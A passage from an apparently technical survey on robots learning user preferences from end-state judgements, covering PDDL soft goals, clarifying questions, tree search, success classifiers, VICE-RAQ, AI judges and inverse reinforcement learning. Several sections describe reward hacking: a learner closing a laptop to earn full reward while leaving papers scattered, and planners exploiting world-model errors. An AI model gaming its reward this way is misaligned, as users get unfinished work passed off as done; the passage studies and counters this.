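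Small differences in wording change what the planner aims for. Gerevini and Long show that a preference for all tourists to visit Paris counts as one violation whether one tourist misses it or fifty do. If the designer instead writes a separate preference for each tourist, every missed visit counts. A user with five mugs could mean either that one stray mug spoils the desk or that each mug matters separately. The user's comparison of a desk with one stray mug and a desk with two would show which the user means. The language also has no degrees of satisfaction, so a slightly crooked stack of papers has to count as either stacked or not.

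PDDL3 can also express preferences about the states a plan passes through, such as keeping a truck clean throughout. Wright, Mattmüller and Nebel distinguish these soft trajectory constraints from soft goals, which concern only the terminal state. End-state judgements can supply the penalties for failing to meet soft goals.

Planners don't need special methods for soft goals. Keyder and Geffner (2014), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, which first appeared in 2009, turn them into ordinary goals with a simple trick:

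1. The designer adds an "end" action, after which the robot can do no more real work.
2. For each soft goal, the planner must then either collect it or forgo it.
3. Collecting is free but possible only if the condition holds. Forgoing is possible only if it doesn't, and costs as much as the goal is worth.

The lowest-cost plan for the new problem is the plan with the highest net benefit for the old one. This method also works when points are given to combinations of facts, so a planner can use a generalised additive utility with interactions like the coaster user's.

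Keyder and Geffner tested this translation on problems from planning competitions. Among planners that guarantee the best plan, the strongest ordinary planner solved 78 of the translated problems, while the winner of the competition's net benefit track had solved 71 of the originals. Among planners without that guarantee, LAMA, an ordinary planner, found the best plan or tied for it in 97 of 110 problems, and the best specialised planner did so in 34. These planners are old, but the translation is still useful because it lets a designer use the best current ordinary planner.

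### When several utility functions remain possible

After a few answers, the robot usually still has several candidate utility functions. It can maximise expected utility, which averages over the candidates and over the possible results of its actions, and then subtract the cost:

$$\mathbb{E}_{u,\,s_n}\big[u(s_n)\big]-\sum_{a\in\pi}C(a)$$

This can lead to a different plan from trusting the most probable candidate. Suppose the robot is 80% sure that some loose papers are old drafts. Throwing them away is worth 5 points if they are drafts and $-30$ if they aren't. Stacking them is worth 3 points either way. Throwing them away has an expected utility of $0.8\times5-0.2\times30=-2$, so the robot should stack them.

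*MIGU* (2026), a method for robots that receive ambiguous instructions, uses a simpler rule. When the robot acts without asking a question, it carries out the most probable interpretation. This is adequate when every mistake is equally bad, and *MIGU* scores them all as zero. But throwing away papers is clearly worse than misplacing a mug.

If the robot won't learn anything more about the user while it works, the planner can average the candidate utility functions once and then treat the average as the user's known utility function. The candidates have to be on a common scale, or the one with the largest numbers will dominate the average.

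### Asking during the task

Asking a user every question beforehand isn't always practical. A robot city guide may meet each tourist only once, and some of its questions will turn out not to matter. Lindsay and colleagues therefore treat questions as actions the planner can choose, each with a penalty. They call this within-task preference elicitation.

Their planner starts with a list of user attributes, such as whether the tourist likes outdoor, educational or social activities. These attributes determine the utility function, but their values are unknown at first. Each question reveals the value of one attribute, and the designer can restrict when the robot may ask it, for example by allowing a question about museums only at a museum. Watching whether the tourist looks bored can also count as a question.

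The result is a plan with branches, one for each answer. The planner scores the whole tree by adding up the net benefit for every type of user:

$$\sum_x\Big[u_x(s_x)-\sum_{a}C(a)-\sum_{e}C(e)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a type of user, defined by one combination of attributes, and $s_x$ is the end state that type gets. The inner sums run over the actions $a$ and questions $e$ on that type's branch. Every type has equal weight.

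For example, suppose a tour has time for one stop and half of tourists are sociable. The pub is worth 40 points to a sociable tourist and 20 to anyone else, the park is worth 30 to everybody, and asking "Do you like social activities?" loses 3 points. Without asking, the robot can expect 30 points from either stop. If it asks, it can take sociable tourists to the pub and the others to the park, for an expected $(40+30)/2-3=32$ points, so it should ask. If the park were worth 45, the robot would go there whatever the answer, so asking would only lose 3 points.

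The branching version was too slow for all but small problems, so Lindsay and colleagues use an approximation in which an ordinary planner chooses both each question and its answer. This makes the planner too optimistic. In a first version, the robot would go to the pub and afterwards assume, without ever asking, that the tourist was sociable. They fix this by awarding points as soon as the robot achieves a goal, based on the information it has at that moment. If it hasn't asked, the goal earns the average or the minimum of its points over the possible users, so the planner can score more by asking first.

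This remedy can make the robot ask too much. If the pub is the only possible stop, the answer can't change the plan. But the robot asks anyway, because the planner compares 30 points without asking to $40-3=37$ points with asking, assuming the user says "yes". Lindsay and colleagues point out that a designer can remove questions from a finished plan, since any branch works for any user, even if it isn't the best one for them. A final check could therefore delete the questions that aren't worth the points deducted for asking them.

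The table compares the paper's planner with one that never asks and instead uses average utilities. It shows how much asking reduced the total cost, which includes the points missed on goals.

| Task | Problems | Questions only at relevant moments | Questions at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| City tours | 20 | 7.4% | 8.5% |
| Giving instructions about packages | 10 | 8.0% | 9.9% |
| Rover missions | 20 | 6.7% | 9.4% |
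| Serving cocktails | 10 | not tested | 6.6% |

Asking at any time helped more, probably because some answers would change the plan from the beginning. In the tours and cocktails, people who liked few things benefited most, since a planner that uses averages commits them to activities or drinks they don't enjoy.

The comparison doesn't show whether asking during the task is better than asking beforehand, because the other planner couldn't ask at all. The utilities were synthetic, and the simulated users always matched them exactly. The questions were about users' tastes, but the same method could treat asking "Would you rather I left the desk like this or like that?" as an action with a cost.

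*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to language models. The method keeps a weighted list of guesses, in ordinary language, about what the user wants. It simulates the user's possible answers to a question to estimate whether the question is worth asking.

In a simulated kitchen where a language model played all the users, the method satisfied 56% of the preferences of users it had no examples of. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as the method. Asking every time was also worse than the method, by about six percentage points. Some preferences concerned the order of the work, such as serving drinks first.

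In a separate question-answering task, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also let simulated users correct an answer after receiving it. Their method then asked fewer questions, because a correction often supplied the information it would have asked for. A robot that can easily undo its work could likewise tidy the desk and learn from the user's verdict instead of asking first. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) uses a cruder rule. Its robot asks whenever its uncertainty about the person's goal exceeds the penalty for interrupting, so it would interrupt even when one plan suited every goal it was considering.

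### Searching for a tidy table

With pictures instead of yes/no facts, a planner can't list every possible end state. Kee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible moves and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. Their learned tidiness score guides the search. Each round has four steps:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the current photograph, the program follows moves already in the tree, choosing the move $a$ in state $s$ with the highest value of
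$$\frac{Q(s,a)}{N(s,a)}+c\sqrt{\frac{2\log N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$
where $Q(s,a)$ is the total value found after that move, $N(s,a)$ is how often the program has tried it and $N(s)$ is how often it has visited the state. The first term favours moves that have led to tidy tables, and the second favours moves it has rarely tried.
2. **Expansion.** At the edge of the tree, a second neural network proposes a new pick-and-place move, and the program makes a picture of the result.
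3. **Simulation.** The program values the new picture. The tidiness score counts for 70%. The other 30% depends on whether further moves by the second network lead to a fully tidy table.
4. **Backpropagation.** It adds this value to every move on the path that led there.

After many rounds, the robot makes whichever first move the program tried most often, takes a new photograph and searches again. Moves carry no penalty, but the robot has to finish within ten of them.

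Kee and colleagues trained the score on part of a collection of 224,225 simulated scenes. They count a table as tidy if it scores above 0.85. They chose this threshold partly because 17 people began to call tables tidy at an average score of 0.849. Among scenes held back from training, 92.2% of those above the threshold were fully tidy, and 71.8% of the fully tidy scenes scored above it.

The success rates of 88.5% in simulation and 85% on the real robot (17 of 20 trials) need some care, because the planner was trying to raise the same score that determined whether it had succeeded. The 92.2% comes from scenes not selected for their scores, so the share of mistakes may be larger among tables that a search picked for their high scores.

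In another test, which didn't depend on the score, the 17 participants moved objects in pictures of finished tables until they were satisfied. On average, they moved objects a total of 57 cm on tables arranged by Kee and colleagues' method, compared with 65 cm and 88 cm for two methods that arrange objects from descriptions. The average was 60 cm for a version of Kee and colleagues' method trained only on labels of "fully tidy" or "not fully tidy", and participants found its tables about as demanding to correct as the full method's. In this test, therefore, training on grades between 0 and 1 was little better than training on simple success labels.

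### Learning the preference and planning with it

If a robot leaves a desk in a state the user dislikes, it may have learned the user's preference incorrectly, or it may have learned it correctly but planned badly. Two studies separate these possibilities.

In *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints*, Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues (2024) test only the learning. They assume that the robot knows its task, setting a table in a simulated home, and has to learn how the user wants the fridge and drawers left at the end, how often to open them, and in what order to work. Only the first of these preferences is about the end state. Simulated users compared ten pairs of trajectories, and a neural network used their answers to predict all three preferences in a form that a PDDL planner can use.

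The network got all three right 72% of the time when users made no mistakes. This fell to 65% with a little noise and to at most 22% with the amount the researchers call typical. A simpler method, which picked at random among the preferences that fitted every answer, was right 90% of the time without noise but only 7% with the typical amount. Ten comparisons are therefore too few for this method if users are that inconsistent. It also gives every preference the same fixed importance, so the robot doesn't learn how much effort a closed fridge is worth. Narcomey and colleagues didn't test plans made from the predicted preferences.

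Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring the Unspoken*, measure both halves with a benchmark of 290 preferences and 5,000 test cases. In each test case, a model receives three demonstrations by a user and then a vague instruction in a new room, such as "prepare an apple". The researchers count the steps they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's plan into the correct one. The table gives the average count for GPT-5.5, which they added in a later revision and tested with the demonstrations as text.

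| How the model got the preference | Preferences about placement and handling | Preferences about order |
|---|---|---|
| Planned directly from demonstrations | 6.07 | 21.92 |
| Stated the preference in words, then planned | 2.41 | 12.48 |
| Received the true preference in words | 0.14 | 9.77 |

The correct plans averaged 16 steps for preferences about placement and handling and 36 for preferences about order. When GPT-5.5 was given the user's true placement preference, its plans were almost perfect. This is encouraging for learning from end-state judgements, which can supply placement preferences without demonstrations. Plans for order preferences had many errors even when the true preference was given, so learning those preferences better wouldn't be enough to correct the plans.

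General knowledge also explains much of the model's accuracy. Without any demonstrations, GPT-5.5 named the right preference 82% of the time for placement and handling, but only 19% of the time for order. Each test involved only one preference, so the results don't show how well the model would plan for a user whose preferences conflict.

### Ideals out of reach

A robot may be unable to produce the desk arrangement a user likes best, for example because the coaster is missing. An additive utility still ranks the arrangements the robot can produce. A robot that has only success labels or a goal condition has no reason to improve the desk if it can't reach an acceptable arrangement.

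The robot can avoid some of this by planning before it asks. *Counting and Reasoning with Plans* (2025) describes how a program can determine which soft goals are achievable, find the largest set that can be achieved together and explain why the full set can't. The robot could then tell the user that the coaster is missing and ask only about desks it can produce.

The planner sometimes misses a state that the robot could reach. In Lindsay and colleagues' large problems, it typically started with the shortest plan, which skips every goal, and sometimes ran out of time before finding a better one. Serving cocktails was hard because each drink takes many steps before it earns any points. To the user, the robot would appear to be ignoring the drinks.

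### Wrong predictions

A planner can also choose a plan because the dynamics model wrongly predicts its result. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, show that searching longer can make this worse. They studied planners that try to match a picture of the goal using world models, which are dynamics models that predict the features of future images. A common planner, the cross-entropy method, tries 300 action sequences in the model, keeps the 30 with the best predicted results, tries new sequences similar to those, and repeats.

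In one task, an agent had to get through a door between two rooms. 56% of the plans worked after 11 rounds of search, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, although the predicted results kept improving. A longer search finds more plans whose predicted results are better than their actual ones. In seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, that share was at most 8%.

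On the doorway task, the predicted cost distinguished failed plans from successful ones about as well as chance. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer the actions from the predicted states, and penalised plans whose actions didn't match the inferred ones. This raised success from 39% to 76%. Errors in the training data had caused much of the trouble, and a model retrained on corrected data reached 82%.

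Stronger search doesn't always exploit the model's errors more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares planners by how far their predicted returns exceed their actual returns. All of them overestimated their returns by similar amounts, and a planner that combined sampling with a more powerful optimiser was no worse than sampling alone.

*SAFER* (2026) lists several ways to keep a planner where its model is reliable, including ensembles of models, short predictions that start from real data, and penalties for uncertainty. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) instead retrains the model on the results of carrying out the planner's action sequences.

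### States nobody has judged

The same problem affects the utility function. Suppose 1,000 possible desks are equally good, and the learned utility of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The desk with the highest learned utility will be overrated by about 3.2 points on average, compared with 1.4 points if there are only eight desks. The planner therefore tends to choose desks that the utility function overrates, especially when it considers many desks.

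Errors are usually larger for desks unlike any the user has judged. A network that scores neat stacks and clear surfaces highly might give its highest score to a desk with all the papers on top of the closed laptop. If the examples included no desk like this, the network has not learned that the user wants to be able to open the laptop. A reinforcement learner can exploit a goal classifier in the same way. A designer can subtract a penalty from a desk's score when the utility functions in an ensemble disagree about it, but this also steers the robot away from unfamiliar desks that the user would have loved.

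As in ReQueST, the robot can guard against this by showing the user the predicted result before it moves anything, and planning again if they object.

The user's approval doesn't protect against a wrong dynamics model. In the doorway task, all but one of the failed plans had predicted end states that looked as realistic as actual images, so a user would have had no reason to reject them. The robot therefore also has to compare the predicted picture with the desk after it acts. If they differ, the dynamics model or the gripper is at fault. If they match and the user is still unhappy, the picture probably left out something the user cares about.

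The planner may also miss a good arrangement of the desk. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) mentions a test for this from machine translation, where researchers use the model to score a known good answer. The robot could likewise score an arrangement that the user made. If the user's arrangement scores higher than the planner's choice and the robot could have produced it with no more effort, the search failed. If it scores lower although the user prefers it, the utility function is wrong.

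## Reinforcement learning from success labels

Planning needs a dynamics model, and for many physical tasks nobody has a good one. It is hard to predict how a cloth will fall over a box, or how far a mug will slide when a gripper pushes it. A reinforcement learner doesn't need these predictions, because it improves its policy (the rule that chooses its next action) by trial and error. However, it needs a reward for every state it visits, and it may visit tens of thousands of states while learning one task, which is more than any user would judge.

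A goal classifier can do most of the judging instead. The user labels a small number of states, and a designer trains the classifier on the labels. The classifier then estimates the probability of success in every other state, and the learner's reward in state $s$ is

$$r(s)=\log p(\text{success}\mid s)$$

The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability of success, so it is 0 if the classifier is certain of success, −0.7 if the probability is 50%, and −4.6 if it is 1%. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang et al., 2019) points out that this logarithm often rises smoothly as the robot approaches its goal. For example, if the user wants a mug on its coaster, a mug near the coaster may earn −3 and one at the far edge of the desk −5, although the user would reject both. These differences guide a robot that hasn't succeeded yet.

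### Good endings and good averages

A reinforcement learner maximizes its total reward, which counts time spent in good states as well as the final result. Suppose a run lasts ten steps and the robot's reward at each step is the success probability. A robot that stays at a desk scored 0.6 gets a total reward of 6. A robot that spends eight steps at desks scored 0 and the last two at a desk scored 1.0 gets only 2, so the learner favors the first run even though the second ends in a better state.

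Taking logarithms doesn't help. If the desks along the way each have a 1% probability of success, the first run earns −5.1 and the second −36.8. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) explains that adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the learner maximises the probability that every step is a success, an objective the paper calls the ALL query. This suits a robot that has to keep its balance, but it doesn't suit tidying a desk, because the desk often gets messier first.

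The AT query requires success at one chosen time, and the robot receives a reward only then. If that time is the last step, the second run scores higher, 0 to −0.5, as it would under a utility function over end states. But the robot gets only one number for a whole run and has to work out which of its actions led to it.

Their ANY query asks for at least one success at any time during the run. Its probability is

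$$1-\prod_t\big(1-p(\text{success}\mid s_t)\big)$$

In a simulated test, a robot arm threw a block towards a target. The block's average distance from the target was almost the same with ALL (0.59) and ANY (0.61), but its closest approach was 0.36 with ALL and 0.25 with ANY. These results come from only five trials and varied by about 0.2, so they are weak evidence.

The ANY query has two weaknesses when the goal is a finished desk. A robot that tidies the desk and then knocks over the mug still satisfies the query, unless the run stops at the first success. The formula also treats each step as an independent chance of success, so ten steps at the desk rated 0.6 give a 99.99% chance. If the 0.6 reflects uncertainty about whether the user would accept this desk, waiting there doesn't make acceptance more likely.

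A designer can also keep a reward at every step by paying the robot for changes in utility. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ then earns $u(s')-u(s)$. The terms in the middle of the run cancel, which leaves the utility of the end state minus the utility of the starting state. If both robots start at the 0.6 desk, the one that stays earns 0 and the one that moves on earns 0.4. Lifting the mug off its coaster and putting it back earns nothing. (If the learner discounts later rewards, the designer has to multiply $u(s')$ by the discount factor.)

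### Classifier exploitation

These remedies all assume that the classifier is right. Even a classifier that wrongly accepts only 1% of unsuccessful states can produce more false successes than real ones. A robot that visits 50,000 unsuccessful states will encounter about 500 false successes, and if it has really succeeded 20 times by then, that is 25 false successes for every real one. The learner then changes its policy to return to the states that received the most reward, so false successes soon make up far more than 1% of the states it visits, a problem researchers call classifier exploitation.

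As with learned utilities, the errors often come from gaps in the examples. If every rejected desk in the training data has an open laptop, a classifier can classify them all correctly by checking only whether the laptop is open. The robot then closes the laptop, collects the full reward and leaves the papers where they are. Singh and colleagues conclude that a designer who relies on a fixed set of examples must include failures from the whole range of possible states to prevent such exploitation. For this task, that would mean photographing every kind of untidy desk in advance, which nobody can do.

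Early classifiers often had error rates well above 1%. Mohtasib, Ghalamzan and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Task Success Classifiers for Robotic Manipulation from Few Real Demonstrations*, trained several designs on five demonstrations per task and tested them with new backgrounds and distracting objects. In five kitchen tasks, a standard network recognised only 52% of successes on average. The best design recognised 91%, and almost everything it accepted was a real success. In ten other tasks, the best design recognised 80% of successes, and about 6% of the images it accepted were failures. All the test images came from demonstrations, so a learner that seeks out high scores would probably find more errors.

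### VICE

VICE, the method that Fu and colleagues built on their queries, collects failures automatically. The user supplies only examples of success, and the method repeats three steps:

1. The robot follows its current policy and records the states it visits.
2. The classifier learns to distinguish the user's examples from the robot's states.
3. The policy learns from the classifier's new rewards.

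If the robot discovers that closing the laptop is enough to earn a high reward, its records will come to include many desks with a closed laptop and scattered papers. At the next update these desks count as failures, so their reward falls.

A robot that gets better at the task will also have its real successes counted as failures. To see why this does limited harm, suppose the classifier trains on equal numbers of user examples and robot states. The best possible classifier then gives a state the score $a/(a+b)$, where $a$ is the state's share of the user's examples and $b$ is its share of the robot's states. A false success never appears among the user's examples, so it scores 0. A real success that is equally common in both scores 0.5. VICE also corrects for the robot's own habits by using a classifier of the form

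$$D(s,a)=\frac{p(s,a)}{p(s,a)+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The reward comes from the learned part, $p$, which can stay high for real successes even when the robot produces many of them.

Fu and colleagues compared VICE with two alternatives: a fixed classifier, whose examples of failure came from a robot acting at random, and a learner that received the true success signal. The table gives the final distance from the goal with the ANY query, averaged over five trials.

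| Simulated task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross a maze | 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Walk to a goal on four legs | 500 | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Push an object to a goal | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier, the four-legged robot ended further from its goal, on average, than the 3 metres at which it started. In two of the tasks, VICE outperformed the true success signal. That signal is 1 inside the goal region and 0 everywhere else, so it gives no guidance until the robot first reaches the region. The rewards in VICE can rise along the way.

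The second column shows the drawback, since hardly any user would take 10,000 photographs of a correctly placed object. Singh and colleagues add that VICE needs millions of steps of experience because it can't reuse data collected under earlier policies.

### VICE-RAQ

Singh and colleagues adapted the method to a real robot arm. Their version, VICE-RAQ, reuses old experience and replaces most of the examples with questions (RAQ stands for reinforcement learning with active queries). It works as follows:

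1. The user supplies photographs of the finished task, 80 per task in the robot experiments.
2. The robot acts, and stores each camera image and action in a buffer.
3. The classifier learns to distinguish the user's photographs from images in the buffer. The photographs come without actions, so the program fills in the actions that the current policy would take.
4. The policy learns from the buffer, with the classifier's score as its reward.
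5. At fixed intervals, the robot shows the user the highest-scoring image since the last question and asks whether it is a success. If the user says yes, the image joins the success examples.

Choosing the highest-scoring image makes sense because only a state that the classifier accepts can be a false success. Singh and colleagues also tried asking about the images the classifier was most uncertain about, as other query rules do, and got worse results.

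In VICE-RAQ, a user's "no" changes nothing, because every image in the buffer already counts as a failure. The buffer therefore provides the main protection against exploitation, while the user's "yes" answers add new examples of success that the robot has reached. Singh and colleagues also tested RAQ alone, which trains only on labelled images and so relies on the user's "no" answers to remove false successes.

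The robot arm learned three tasks from small camera images, without any measurement of where its own joints or the objects were.

| Task | Questions | Robot time | VICE-RAQ | RAQ alone | VICE with reused experience | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 1.5 hours | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
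| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 3 hours | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

Each success rate comes from ten trials, so the figures of 100% are rough. A policy with a true success rate of 74% would succeed in all ten trials about 5% of the time. But the gap between 100% and the fixed classifier's 0% is far too large to be chance.

The bookshelf had more than one empty slot, and the user's photographs showed books in different slots. The robot learned to choose a slot for the book based on where it started, usually the nearest one. If it had tried to match a single goal photograph, it would have carried the book to the same slot every time. A classifier can represent a set of acceptable end states, which is closer to what most users want.

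Singh and colleagues contrast their 50 to 75 questions with the roughly 1,000 comparisons that Christiano and colleagues used to train simulated robots. This contrast makes success labels seem to save more human effort than the evidence supports. The users of VICE-RAQ also supplied 80 photographs, so they provided between 105 and 155 judgements per task. Christiano and colleagues also taught movements, such as running, rather than finished results. However, VICE-RAQ worked with a real arm and camera images, which are harder to learn from than a simulator's exact measurements. A fair comparison would teach the same task both ways, which neither study did.

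### Learning without a separate reward model

VICE-RAQ trains one network to classify the present state and others to learn which actions lead to good states later. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) omits the separate state classifier. It calls the problem example-based control because the user supplies only examples of success. Its method, recursive classification of examples, trains a classifier $C(s,a)$ to predict whether taking action $a$ in state $s$ will lead to success later.

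For the user's examples, the training label is 1. For an ordinary step that leads from $s$ to $s'$, the label depends on the classifier's own prediction for the next step:

$$y=\frac{\gamma w}{1+\gamma w},\qquad w=\frac{C(s',a')}{1-C(s',a')}$$

Here $a'$ is the action the policy would take next, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $w$ is the estimated probability of later success. If $C(s',a')$ is 0.4, then $w$ is 0.67, and with $\gamma=0.99$ the label for the earlier step is just under 0.4. A step therefore gets a high label when the prediction for the next step is high. Over many updates, high predictions spread backwards from finished desks to the moves that produce them, and the policy learns to choose actions with high predictions.

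The method still rewards time spent in fairly good states. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, when the number of states is finite, the method is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward of $(1-\gamma)\,p(\text{success}\mid s)$ at every step. Suppose a robot is at the 0.6 desk, eight steps from the 1.0 desk, with no time limit. Staying is worth 0.6. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, moving is worth $0.99^8=0.92$, so the robot should move. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, moving is worth only 0.43, so it should stay.

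With 200 success examples per task, the method beat VICE and several other methods in seven simulated tasks. In some tasks, such as hammering a nail into a board, the other methods made no progress. The method struggled with harder tasks when it had to learn from images. Its predictions were poorly calibrated, so a designer can't read a prediction of 80% as an 80% chance that the user will accept the result.

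A state can score higher just because the user photographs it often, as in a Bradley-Terry fit that pairs photographs with failures. Eysenbach and colleagues describe a person who usually puts things away on a shelf at eye level, while the robot mostly works near the floor. Suppose the upper shelf appears in 80% of the person's photographs and 20% of the robot's experience, and the lower shelf appears in the rest. Dividing the person's share by the robot's gives $80/20=4$ for the upper shelf and $20/80=0.25$ for the lower one, so the robot estimates that the upper shelf is 16 times as likely to count as a success, although the person may have used it only because it was easier to reach. If the user labels states on both shelves instead, the robot can learn that both are acceptable.

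### Labels for whole runs

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models learn from demonstrations before trial and error, so they succeed often enough for a person to label whole runs, which removes the need for a goal classifier.

*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) turns each label into a reward. The robot loses 1 point for every step before the last. At the last step it loses nothing if the run succeeded and a large amount, $C_{\text{fail}}$, if it failed. This is net benefit in another form, with success worth $C_{\text{fail}}$ points and each step subtracting one. The robot can't gain by lingering in a fairly good state, because every extra step loses a point. The labels again don't determine how much time a success is worth, so the designer has to choose.

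A value network then learns to predict the remaining reward from any moment in a run. If the prediction improves by enough after an action, the program marks the action as good. The policy trains on all the runs, good and bad, with these marks as an extra input. In use, the robot sets this input to "good" so that the policy produces actions of that kind. This method more than doubled the number of successful runs per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The robots also learned from people who took over to correct mistakes, so the gains did not come from the labels alone. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) applies the same kind of reward to desktop tasks.

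*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) better isolates the contribution of labels, because operators no longer demonstrated the task or corrected the robots. They only labelled each run as a success or failure and reset the scene. Up to 96 robots practised the same task and shared one policy. The policy imitates only successful runs, and failures determine which parts of those runs it is trained on most. The program takes up to three seconds from shortly before the end of a failed run, looks for similar moments in successful runs, and trains the policy more often on what the robots did there.

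Across five tasks, the average success rate rose from 81.0% to 97.3%. Success at packing a phone and its accessories into a box rose from 79.2% to 98.3% with 96 robots. The researchers tested each policy 120 times on two robots that hadn't contributed training data. With only eight robots, success rates for packing and for assembling a stool fell below their starting levels, possibly because the successful runs were too few and too similar. The method also depends on a good starting policy. Demonstrations had brought the average to 36.3%, and human corrections had raised it to 81.0% before the robots began learning from labels alone.

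### AI models as judges

A person still has to watch every run, or at least inspect its result. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can do this much more cheaply. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) estimates that a model trained to judge whether a robot has completed its instruction costs about 19 cents in computing per 1,000 runs.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models as replacements for a human judge. Each model rated the final state in 2,831 robot videos from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). The best, their own RoboReward 8B, was off by 0.67 points on average, GPT-5 by 0.81 and the worst model by 1.61. They then trained a real robot arm on two tasks with different judges. The table gives its success rates over 20 trials.

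| Judge during training | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 was off by 0.91 points in the video test, only about a quarter of a point more than RoboReward 8B, but the robot learned far less with Gemini as the judge. In simulations, a judge's accuracy also correlated strongly with the robot's final performance (correlation of 0.83).

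In other simulations, Lee and colleagues trained models to predict either plain success or progress towards the goal. Robots learned much more slowly from predicted success than from predicted progress. True success labels worked well, so the problem was the prediction errors rather than the yes/no format. A wrong "yes" gives a failed run the full reward, while a progress score that is one point too high adds only a little to the reward.

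Newer models still make many mistakes. Chen measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge gets right, so guessing scores 50%.

| Judge | Runs by a robot type in RoboJev's training data | Runs from other labs |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev-27B | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |

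The table isn't a fair ranking, because RoboJev received ten images per run, plus extra camera views where available, while the general-purpose models received four. But the general-purpose models' performance dropped about as much as RoboJev's on runs from other labs, which suggests that those runs were harder to judge and not just unfamiliar to RoboJev.

Errors of this size matter most when the robot rarely succeeds. Suppose it succeeds in 50 of 1,000 runs, and the judge correctly labels 78% of successes and 78% of failures. The judge accepts 39 successes and 209 failures, so 84% of the runs it rewards are failures. The actual share depends on whether the judge more often accepts failures or rejects successes. RoboJev tended to underestimate success in the other labs, so more of its mistakes there were probably rejections. Chen hasn't yet trained a robot with RoboJev, and warns that a learner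 could exploit its errors.

A picture of the end state is often not enough for these judges. With only the final images, RoboJev's chance of rating a random success above a random failure fell from 89% to 78% on runs from other labs. The gripper may hide the object in the last frame, while an earlier frame shows where it went, so the drop doesn't mean that success depended on how the robot got there. People have the same difficulty. The person who labelled 200 videos published by robot owners found 65 too unclear to call a success or a failure. A tidying robot could remove one cause of doubt by moving its arm out of the way before taking the last photograph.

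A judge of whole runs also gives no guidance during the run. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (Verghese and Atkeson, 2026) suggests pairing such a judge with a reward at every step. The paper's per-step reward measures whether objects move as they do in videos of people doing the same task. A designer who adds the two rewards has to ensure that the per-step rewards from a long run can't outweigh a poor result.

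Even an accurate judge applies the written instruction, not the preferences of a particular user. If the instruction is "tidy the desk", the judge may accept a desk with the laptop open, and then the robot won't learn that this user wants it closed. The user can add this to the instruction if they think of it. They can also check the runs that the judge accepts, much as in VICE-RAQ. In the example with 1,000 runs, they would check 248. They would catch the 209 false successes, unless these looked successful to them too, and would miss only the 11 real successes that the judge had rejected.

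## Comparison with inferring preferences from demonstrations

A user who wants a mug put away can judge where the robot leaves it, or can put it away while the robot watches. The second option is a demonstration, which shows the robot both an end state and a way of reaching it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations by assuming that the user's behaviour roughly maximises it. This inference is difficult because people act for many reasons, only some of which concern the result.

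### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced a widely used version of the method in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They describe a trajectory $\tau$ by its feature counts $f(\tau)$, such as the number of steps walked, and assume that its total reward is a weighted sum of these counts, $\theta\cdot f(\tau)$. If actions have predictable results, the probability that a person produces $\tau$ is

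$$P(\tau\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'}e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau')}}$$

where the sum runs over every trajectory the person could have produced. Trajectories with the same total reward are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. This is the Bradley-Terry model with all possible trajectories as the options instead of two. Many distributions match the average feature counts in the demonstrations, and this one has the maximum entropy, which means that it favours particular trajectories no more than the match requires.

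To fit the weights, the program compares the average feature counts in the demonstrations with the averages that the current weights predict. If people walked three steps on average and the weights predict five, the program penalizes walking more. It repeats this for every feature until the averages match.

Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The features were the miles driven on each type of road and the number of turns of each kind. For trips held back from training, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for the fastest route. The program received the destination of every trip, so it learned drivers' preferences about routes but not about destinations.

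### One mug, two explanations

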